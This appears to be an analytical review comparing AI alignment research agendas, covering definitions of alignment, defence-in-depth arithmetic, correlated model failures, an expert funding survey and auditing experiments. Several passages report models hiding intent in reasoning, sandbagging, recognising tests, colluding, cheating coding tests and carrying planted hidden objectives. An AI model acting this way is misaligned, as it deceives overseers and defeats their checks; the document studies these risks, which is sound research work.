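Researchers apparently try many different remedies even when they agree on what might go wrong. The compilers tagged 29 agendas for the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, 26 for the danger that a superintelligence could fool human supervisors, and 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values. These counts weigh against the suggestion that alignment has many approaches because researchers have many threat models. If that were the main reason, each problem should have only a few agendas.

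The tags are only the compilers' best guesses, and an agenda can have several, so this is fairly weak evidence. A problem is also narrower than a full threat model. Only three agendas address the danger that somebody else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, partly because the compilers left out policy. None addresses the worry that the plans needed to prevent a catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand.

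#### How many people work on the largest agenda

Lists of outputs make effort look more evenly spread than it is. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on iterative alignment "in some sense", mainly on the teams at AI companies that turn newly trained models into usable products. Only 85 of the about 600 technical staff in the independent count of the field were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

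The two estimates can both be roughly right, because they count different people. Most engineers who teach a chatbot to follow instructions would not appear on a list of safety researchers. If the groups don't overlap, iterative alignment has at least 45% of the combined staff, and the effective number of agendas is at most about five, however evenly everyone else is spread. If the product teams don't count as alignment researchers, that number could be several times higher. The industry also has an obvious commercial reason to pay for this work, so fear of extinction isn't needed to explain the largest agenda on the list.

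The review has had at least one embarrassing mistake. A reader from AE Studio, a company the review covers, pointed out that the company's three listed outputs had correct links but apparently invented titles. A critique listed beside them did not seem to exist, and its web address was plainly a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. The compilers said they had written the review entirely themselves and had used language models only for specific jobs. According to *Methodology*, these included extracting details from web pages and the final formatting.

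One bad entry hardly affects the counts. It matters more to people who use the review to find papers, because a newcomer may be unable to tell an invented paper from an obscure one.

### Three meanings of alignment

The schemes so far sort ways of reaching a goal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who use the word "alignment" don't all have the same goal. For each use of the word, they ask what has to be aligned and to what, and they describe three ideals.

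Task reliability means that a system does what people want. By this standard, any shortfall from the best possible output counts as misalignment, including a wrong description of a photograph. Much work on learning from feedback shares this ideal, since it aims to make a model's visible behaviour match what its users or developers want.

Social judiciousness concerns systems in the setting where people use them. By this standard, a system is misaligned if it creates, continues or worsens harmful trends in society. A video service whose recommendations maximise clicks, as its designers intended, would meet the standard of task reliability, but it would fail the social standard if it made viewers addicted or more polarised. Changing the model might not be enough to fix this, because the fault may lie in how a company has chosen to use it.

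Takeover avoidance, the ideal most closely tied to the fear of extinction, concerns what very capable future systems will try to achieve. Such a system could give excellent answers while hiding an aim that people would reject, so researchers may learn little from its present behaviour.

| Ideal | What has to be aligned | Aligned to what | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | Developers' intentions | Not mainly defined by a danger |
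| Social judiciousness | AI systems in actual use | A moral or social standard from outside | Incompetent systems or competent ones |
| Takeover avoidance | What advanced AI optimises for | Aims that do not lead to takeover | Competent systems with the wrong aims |

Researchers would view debate differently under each ideal. Someone interested in task reliability would use it to get correct answers to hard questions, while someone worried about takeover would use it to supervise a system that might be hiding something. A researcher concerned with social effects might ask who gets to judge, and whether training a system to win arguments also makes it better at manipulating people. Jha and colleagues don't discuss debate in this way, but they include highly persuasive AI among the social worries. A debater that wins over more judges could therefore count as progress or as a new hazard.

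*Safe AI and moral AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly separates two aims. It calls an AI safe if its behaviour doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and moral if, for example, it follows a widely accepted ethical theory. The essay argues that these two properties are conceptually independent. A machine that does nothing is perfectly safe but has no morals, while one that followed a demanding moral theory might harm a few people to help many.

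Comparing the three ideals would be a better test of whether high stakes produce variety than counting agendas year by year. If high stakes do produce variety, takeover avoidance should have more approaches than the other two ideals, after allowing for the number of people working on each. The Shallow review can't settle this because it concentrates on preventing future systems from having large harmful effects, and nobody has published an equally detailed list of research on AI's social harms. Research on bias and privacy might also have seventy agendas if someone divided it as finely as the review does.

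### When progress on one ideal sets back another

Jha and colleagues also claim that the ideals sometimes conflict. Their main example is hallucination, in which a language model states something false as though it were true. People who worry about misinformation or want reliable answers want models to hallucinate less. But a more accurate model may also be more accurate about its own situation. It might detect that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends, or deliberately do badly so that its developers underestimate it, which researchers call sandbagging. Someone whose main fear is AI takeover could therefore object to reducing hallucination unless developers add safeguards at the same time.

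The example rests on a distinction between harm caused by incompetence and harm caused by competence. A biased program for predicting crime does damage because it predicts badly, so making it more competent might help. More competence makes a system that seeks control more dangerous. Researchers who worry about these opposite failings will sometimes want opposite changes.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a model that hallucinates less is better able to deceive. Whether this is true may depend on how hallucination is reduced. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" need not give it any new knowledge, whereas giving it better access to facts might. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of facts about people, to illustrate how a model can improve at mathematics while becoming less truthful. Their example also suggests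 that a fall in hallucination is not simply a sign of greater skill, since hallucination can rise along with skill.

Jha and colleagues treat the connection as an open question. They propose measuring how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need for scheming, and whether a model that knows more about its situation becomes better at sandbagging. Until someone takes these measurements, the hallucination example is only a possible conflict, and we don't know how common or serious it is.

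Another of their examples has more evidence behind it. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of bad intentions. A developer might train the model to stop writing objectionable thoughts, which makes the text look better to users. OpenAI reported in 2025 that such training can teach a model to hide its intent while some of the bad behaviour continues. The model then looks more aligned by the standard of task reliability, but supervisors lose one of their best ways to detect bad intentions.

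#### Whether the ideals mostly agree

One objection is that conflicts like these are rare, since the same work usually serves all three ideals. Jha and colleagues partly agree. Removing dangerous material from training data, for example, may help prevent both misuse and takeover without making a model much less useful. Outside evaluations could also help with all three ideals.

They answer that even outside evaluation can go wrong, because "evaluation" covers many different tests. An official worried about discrimination might end up paying for a test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent and to suitable methods of evaluation, but its discussion of audits doesn't distinguish between the ideals, so an auditor could follow the law and still check the wrong thing.

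This conflict differs from the one over hidden reasoning. A test for self-replication uses time and money that could have gone to a test for bias, but it doesn't make the model more biased, and a regulator with a larger budget could require both tests. Training that teaches a model to conceal its intentions makes supervision worse however large the budget is. Jha and colleagues' case would be stronger if they distinguished the two conflicts.

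They also say that people who believe the ideals broadly agree should argue for that view, and that they have found no such arguments in the published literature. But they have not counted the conflicts either. A fair test would measure how each method that developers use affects reliability, social harm and the ability to evade supervision. On present evidence, some conflicts are real, but nobody knows what share of the work they affect.

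Jha and colleagues' strongest claim is that no single ideal can unite the three, just as no object can be red all over and green all over at once. This comparison goes too far, because a system could in principle do its tasks well, cause no social harm and have no interest in taking over. Car designers similarly often have to trade speed against safety, yet a car can be both fast and safe. The ideals conflict over particular decisions made while building such a system, and those conflicts still cause problems when developers have limited time.

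Some of the disagreement is about facts. Jha and colleagues point out that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, and infer that people who prioritize another ideal must find a takeover implausible. If so, better evidence about future systems could change their minds. But the inference is a little hasty. A researcher might take the danger seriously and still study bias, because their training suits that work or because they think others are better placed to prevent a takeover.

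The phrase "competing approaches" can be misleading. Most agendas in the Shallow review compete for money and researchers, but a company could filter its data, train a model on feedback, monitor the model's reasoning and inspect its internal workings all at once. The number of agendas can therefore grow a lot without any two of them conflicting.

### Disputes over the field's boundary

The number of approaches also depends on how broadly the field is defined. In November 2023, during a British summit on AI safety, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Brian Chen worked on policy at Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) noted that many people applauded Harris for including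 present harms, but that her speech still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the inclusive definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. They say researchers would tend to give a broad definition if asked, but in practice often make decisions using a narrower one, under which research on bias, privacy or concentrated power is marginal. The two authors ask which definition would do the most good, and argue for the broad one because it lets people judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits.

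The choice has practical effects because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, a discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom governments treat as experts. They conclude that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should work together more closely, and that both groups should have a voice when politicians discuss AI safety.

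However, a definition based on aims is hard to apply. Two engineers on the same product team might do identical work on a chatbot, one to prevent harm and the other to please customers, and only the first would be doing safety research. This matters because iterative alignment is the largest agenda, and people often work on it without thinking of it as one. A broad label can also hide a disagreement. If everyone agrees to call reducing hallucination "safety", someone who thinks it could help a deceptive system will have a harder time getting the objection heard.

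Using the term "AI safety" broadly also has a political drawback. *Alignment and safety part one*, a LessWrong post, accuses the Trump administration and technology interests of conflating "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction alike. Early language model researchers paid a lot of attention to racial and gender bias, which made the attack easier.

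#### Connecting safety and ethics through shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, propose a way for researchers in AI safety and AI ethics to cooperate without first agreeing on a definition. They describe four ways the two sides now deal with each other. Some try to discredit the other side, and some refuse to discuss the differences. Others share conferences but talk past one another, with one panel on fairness and another on alignment. The fourth way, which they recommend and call critical bridging, is to state the disagreements openly and look for particular problems that both sides need to solve.

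To find such problems, the researchers compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They used software to group papers with similar content, then coded the risks and remedies themselves. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm that had already occurred, while safety papers focused on anticipating risks from more capable systems. Both sets of papers discussed concerns about transparency, whether others could reproduce results, and weak governance.

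The two collections were assembled differently. The ethics collection includes everything from two conferences since 2018, except talk and workshop proposals. No conference is devoted entirely to peer-reviewed safety research, so the safety papers come from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 organisations and various individuals, excluding blog posts. Choosing other organisations would have changed the results somewhat. A more basic difficulty is that papers on the same topic may address different problems. In ethics, transparency might mean that a bank has to explain why its software refused someone a loan. A safety researcher might instead want to read a model's internal activations for signs of deception, and progress on that would do little to help the loan applicant.

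Jha and colleagues consider proposals to unify the two literatures premature. They cite the evidence that safety and ethics researchers form separate communities, but argue that data on who works with whom can't show whether the two groups' aims are compatible. They would prefer conferences to have separate submission tracks and reviewers for different meanings of alignment. This might improve reviewing, since a specialist in social harms might be a poor judge of a paper on scheming. But it would also make it easier for each side to keep ignoring the other, and papers about conflicts between the ideals would not clearly fit any one track.

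Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's narrower proposal avoids some of this trouble because people can work on a shared problem while keeping their own aims. Access for outside auditors looks like a good candidate. Tests for racial bias and self-replication need different expertise, but both depend on a company letting outsiders examine its models and publishing enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

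## Comparing approaches by shared weaknesses and by expert ranking

For years, many researchers treated alignment as a search for a single solution. Solving MIRI's shutdown puzzle, for example, required one design that met every requirement at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call this the unitary model of AI safety. They think defence in depth is now more prominent, which means using several protections at once so that safety survives if some fail.

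The idea comes from older industries. Nuclear engineers try to make normal operation very reliable, but they also watch for faults and plan for emergencies. In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each protection is a slice with holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

OpenAI names defence in depth as a core principle of its safety work, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans for preventing misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers. Developers train a model to avoid bad behaviour, add filters that block harmful requests and outputs, and monitor how people use the product after release. The fourth layer is society's ability to withstand harms that the other three fail to prevent. Attackers given ten tries could still get malicious instructions past a leading model's safeguards about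 half the time, according to the developers' own figures.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), layering safeguards can make any system more robust. The size of the gain depends on whether the layers fail in the same cases. An excellent technique may add almost nothing if it fails where the others do, so a mediocre one that works in those cases may be more worth adding.

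### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the first technique fails with probability m1, the second with probability m2, and so on. If the failures are independent, then

chance that all n techniques fail = m1 × m2 × … × mn

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". In the ideal case, where layers fail independently, the value can be calculated by multiplying their failure rates. In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would then all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, and a developer would be better off with a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

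Real techniques probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that three techniques each fail 10% of the time, and that a common condition with a probability of 5% defeats all three. Otherwise they fail independently, at a rate of about 5.3%, which brings each one's total to 10%. The chance that all three fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5.0%, compared with 0.1% under full independence. The common condition accounts for only half of each technique's failures, but it makes joint failure fifty times as likely.

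More techniques with the same weakness would hardly help, because the risk can't fall below 5%. A fourth technique that failed half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 2.5%. This is why Dung and Mai think research money should often go to techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, even if those techniques fail more often.

High stakes lower the risk that people should accept. One such technique is enough for someone who accepts a 10% chance of failure, but someone who accepts only one in ten thousand needs four independent ones. Techniques that share the 5% condition can't reach that level, however many are used. Higher stakes are therefore a reason to use more approaches, but only if the approaches have different weaknesses. When the budget is fixed, as in the earlier allocation argument, the stakes affect whether the best set of layers is good enough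 to release the system, but not which set is best.

### Evidence that AI systems fail together

Most of the measurements concern mistakes by AI models, which matter for any technique that uses one model to check another. In a classic software experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and found that they don't. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two recent studies of the same question with AI programmers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents using 23 models write 48 programs to Knight and Leveson's original specification, and found that the programs shared many failures. Nogueira and colleagues gave twelve models 224 problems, and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved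 reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

Models from different companies also seem to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because all three faced the same outcomes. Even three models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

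*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. More capable models still made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, people will hand more supervision to AI as models improve, while the supervising models share more of the mistakes they are supposed to catch. Using models from several companies would help less than it seems to.

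### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among alignment techniques themselves. They chose seven techniques intended for highly capable systems. RLHF, debate and weak-to-strong generalisation have already come up. The other four are:

- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judges outputs according to rules that people have written.
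- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result and repeats the process.
- Representation engineering, which finds the internal patterns that go with a concept such as honesty and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own to pursue.

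Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a real chance of not providing safety. They focus on seven failure modes that several techniques might share, and leave out weaknesses specific to one technique, such as the possibility that lies are easier to defend than truths in a debate.

The first is that developers may be unwilling or unable to accept the safety tax, which is the money, time or performance they must give up to make a system safe. For example, building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010 would prevent a catastrophe, but too many people would refuse. The second is extreme or sudden growth in what AI can do. The third is deceptive alignment, in which a system starts pretending early in its development to share people's goals so that they won't change it.

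AI systems might also collude against the people supervising them. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other areas. Judging a piece of work may be little easier than doing it. Finally, a system may generalise dangerously, behaving well in training but differently elsewhere, as the CoinRun program did.

In the table, "fails" means the condition can defeat the technique, and "holds" means Dung and Mai don't consider it a particular weakness of the technique.

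| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax too high | holds | holds | holds | unclear | holds | fails | fails |
| Extreme or sudden progress | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Early deceptive alignment | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails | holds | holds |
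| Collusion | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Emergent misalignment | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Judging as hard as doing | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Dangerous generalisation | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their failure modes. The last two have the same ones, and RLHF has all of these except collusion, because people supply its feedback directly. By this analysis, a company that uses all three techniques is therefore exposed to the same five conditions as one that uses RLHF alone. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a common origin, since all three techniques adjust a pretrained neural network with feedback and need judging to be easier than doing.

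Other combinations look better. If representation engineering is added to the cheap techniques, they all fail together only under deceptive alignment or dangerous generalisation. Adding debate as well leaves only dangerous generalisation, under which every technique except Scientist AI fails. Dung and Mai therefore want far more research on fitting debate into the usual way of training models. The inventors of debate meant it to work on systems cleverer than the judge, but there may be a limit to how much cleverer, since, as Dung and Mai point out, gorillas could not reliably judge a debate between humans.

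#### Problems with the table

Dung and Mai's written analysis doesn't always match their table. In the table, they list neither deceptive alignment nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but in the text they write that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. That would give iterated amplification four failure modes instead of two. They also mark the effect of extreme progress on Scientist AI as unclear in the table but count it as a failure mode in the text, partly because a system without goals could still manipulate people or help someone misuse it.

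These differences affect the conclusions. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because they have the fewest failure modes, but in the table representation engineering has only two, the same number as iterated amplification. They later describe representation engineering as vulnerable only to deception. This overlooks their earlier warning that it could teach a system to deceive more skilfully, a risk they had counted as dangerous generalisation.

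The table's entries are the two researchers' judgements, which they call highly exploratory. A "fails" could mean a 2% or a 90% chance of failure. Two techniques with the same entry could also fail independently when the condition arises. If deceptive alignment arose and gave each technique an independent 20% chance of failing, both would fail only 4% of the time. The table identifies where failures might be correlated, but researchers would still have to measure how strongly.

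Unlike the other conditions, a high safety tax defeats a technique by deterring developers from using it, so the layer is missing. Scientist AI and representation engineering share no failure modes in the table, but that helps little if no company will build a Scientist AI. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could, because they would face less pressure to keep up with competitors. Even then, it might not be possible to combine the techniques. Iterated amplification and debate assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas current models learn most of their abilities first. Scientist AI would need new methods from the start.

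Dung and Mai also see value in techniques that nobody uses yet. For example, if future systems began to resist being shut down, developers would benefit from having a different training method ready. This gives funders a reason to support a neglected approach even when it adds nothing to current protections.

Reis and La Cava's argument for training and testing models with different kinds of method leads to a similar conclusion. They call the principle "strategic diversity" and take it from immune systems, which use many types of cell and antibody against different threats, and from independent audits in computer security. Their distinction between behavioural and representational methods fits Dung and Mai's table fairly well, since representation engineering has quite different weaknesses from the feedback methods. But they also class debate and iterated amplification as behavioural, and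 according to Dung and Mai, these have different weaknesses from RLHF and from each other.

Shared weaknesses make it hard to count approaches. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are listed separately, and three communities of researchers may work on them, but a funder worried that they could fail for the same reason should count them as little more than one approach.

### What researchers would fund

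In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers where a funder's next grant would do the most good, a question that analysing weaknesses doesn't answer. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 people, starting with researchers who were lead authors on papers illustrating each area. Fifty-three people, or about 10%, answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave details about themselves were academics, and 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science.

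Respondents picked the categories they knew about and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with two statements about the areas within them. The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

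| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
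| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 47 | Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.89 | 9 |
| 69 | RLAIF | 3.10 | 2.80 | 8.68 | 10 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
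| 75 | Hidden preferences of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

Experts ranked practical testing highest and the general theory of machine learning lowest. Research in six of the top ten areas would improve tests for dangerous abilities. All the areas on interactions among several AI systems ranked in the top 30.

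The exact order means little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. The sixth-place ranking for detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured is more reliable, because 16 people rated that area and largely agreed.

RLAIF does badly both here and in Dung and Mai's table, perhaps for different reasons. Companies already pay for it, so another $10 million might change little even if the technique worked well. Iterated amplification averaged 4 for importance but only 3.22 for tractability, which fits Dung and Mai's view that it is promising but expensive.

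#### Where the experts disagreed

O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement by variance, the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. If half the respondents answered 1 and half answered 5, the variance would be about 4. Averaged over the two questions, it was only 0.29 for detecting hidden abilities and 0.34 for the security of systems made up of several AIs. It was highest, at 2.80, for verifiable and robust architectures. This area comes closest to Scientist AI, the family of techniques with the most unusual weaknesses in Dung and Mai's analysis.

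Respondents broadly agreed on the value of checking whether interpretability methods work, which ranked 13th, but tracing the features and circuits inside a network ranked 60th, with a variance of 2.56. Researchers evidently disagree about mechanistic interpretability, and some share Hendrycks's complaint about the enthusiasm for it.

#### How the questions shaped the ranking

The two-year, $10 million test favours work that produces results quickly. Controlling access to models and hardening the software around them would have tied for third on importance alone, but ranked 44th overall because respondents thought $10 million would achieve little there. A government with a much larger budget should therefore read the list differently from a small foundation.

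The ranking also covers only 76 of the 105 areas. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the other 29, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, because two or fewer people had rated either their importance or their tractability. An area's absence from the ranking therefore doesn't mean that respondents rated it low.

Finally, severe harm in the survey starts at 100 deaths. Respondents who strongly agreed that an area would prevent such harm couldn't add that it might also prevent human extinction, so the ranking can't show whether people who fear extinction prefer different work. It does show that people can support many approaches without considering extinction. Forty of the 76 areas averaged at least 4 for importance, so respondents thought that solving any one of them would make a real difference.

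### Priority lists written by agreement

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) builds on the *International AI Safety Report* and several existing research agendas. An eight-member committee wrote a draft, and more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries commented on it in April 2025. The final version follows a defence-in-depth model, dividing the work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

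The document doesn't rank its priorities, which probably made agreement easier. Its contributors included employees of MIRI and Meta, who could accept that a topic belonged on the list without agreeing on how much money it should get. Each survey respondent gave a separate rating, so disagreements remained visible.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) updated the list after a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The main change was to make societal resilience, which had been a subsection under control in 2025, a fourth part of the structure, because a rise in misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention alone was not enough. It also groups priorities under seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and loss of control, again without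 ranking the areas.

Several of the survey's highly ranked approaches appear on the 2026 list, such as harder tests of hacking ability and real-time monitoring of agents. The list also includes an idea from Scientist AI, which is to use systems without goals to restrain those with goals. Child safety and mental health, by contrast, had no categories of their own in the survey. Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers, papers and earlier agendas influenced several of them.

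Contributors to the 2026 consensus also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. No research ranking can solve this problem. For child safety, the contributors consider the science fairly mature and see adoption as the main obstacle. In such cases, a rule requiring companies to use existing methods would add more protection than another approach would.

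### Ranking work before anyone knows what succeeds

Nobody can yet check expert rankings of alignment research against results, because nobody has had to keep a system far more capable than people under control for years. The rankings reflect informed expectations, and experts may agree about an area because its progress is easy to see. All five areas with the strongest agreement in the survey involve evaluation, monitoring or detection. A grant for a better test can produce one within two years, while people may disagree about whether a grant for agent foundations achieved anything.

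Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues asked them to rate the areas they knew best, and couldn't check for this bias because the survey was anonymous. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of real opportunities, but one would also expect it from people who had chosen to spend their careers on the subject.

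For defence in depth, the survey's bigger drawback is that it scored each area separately. Someone who funded areas in list order would pay for several kinds of test before much else, and a model that recognises tests could defeat many of them at once. According to Bengio and colleagues' 2026 consensus, Apollo Research has already found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that its own evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Work on detecting hidden abilities, also near the top of the list, partly aims to address this shared weakness.

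A better survey would ask what an area adds to the protections a developer already has, and under what conditions they would all fail. It could also ask for testable predictions, such as how often a new monitoring method will catch planted sabotage within two years. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area, and later rounds could use those indicators to check whose judgement had been good.

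## Comparing approaches by experiment

Expert rankings record which methods researchers expect to work. An experiment can test those expectations by applying two methods to the same task and counting how often each succeeds.

A fair experiment requires knowing the right answer, but nobody can look up whether an ordinary model has a hidden aim. Researchers therefore often train a model to misbehave in a particular way and check which method detects it. The competing methods also need similar resources, since a technique that its inventor has tuned for a month will usually beat one that somebody set up in an afternoon. The score has to measure safety, not general ability. A model that has learned more facts will give fewer false answers on a test of truthfulness even if it is just as prone to lying.

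### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the reward models that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

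The result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. Skill or luck could also explain the difference, since the restricted group had only one team. Such games are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess gave 56 versions. The agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It investigated every version 16 times with each set-up, more than 11,000 investigations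 in all. Each time it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI to write many different openings for a text, which the model then continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools also passed 50%, and none of the three examined the model's internals. Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads.

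The ranking depended heavily on how the experimenters had made the models. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, tools that examine a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 models, all with the weaker training, which may partly explain why the tools did worse on other models.

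The agent sometimes missed the right clue when a tool found it. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. An interpretability tool identified features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The experiment therefore compares the tools only as one agent used them, and a better investigator might reverse their ranking.

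AuditBench also has no penalty for false accusations, since every model in it has a hidden behavior. A smaller game that Anthropic ran to check its pre-release audits mixed two harmless models with three saboteurs, so the auditor could also fail by suspecting a harmless model.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, so that people can see which concepts a model is using and strengthen or weaken them. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, few studies of this popular tool had rigorously compared it with standard methods. Most reported indirect measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the original activity.

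Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran such a comparison on two open models, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One task was to detect whether a text contained the concept. The other was steering, which meant making the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept (a), on following the request (b) and on fluency (c), and the overall score was

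score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, as happens when an answer talks about the bridge but ignores the request. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 matches guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
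| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier reading the model's activity) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The sparse autoencoder did worse than plain word counts at detection, although Wu and colleagues note that word counts exploit statistical quirks of AI-written text. Linear probes came second at detection but near the bottom at steering, so the choice of method depends on the task. The autoencoder did poorly partly because software had labelled its features, often badly. Choosing features with labelled examples nearly closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering.

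In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underrated the autoencoders. They labelled features by matching them to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, the autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen first discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and then kept only the 50 best matches. They therefore showed that some features steer well, but not that an engineer could find one for any given concept. They also say that the original study used the same steering strength for every feature, whereas Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for each concept.

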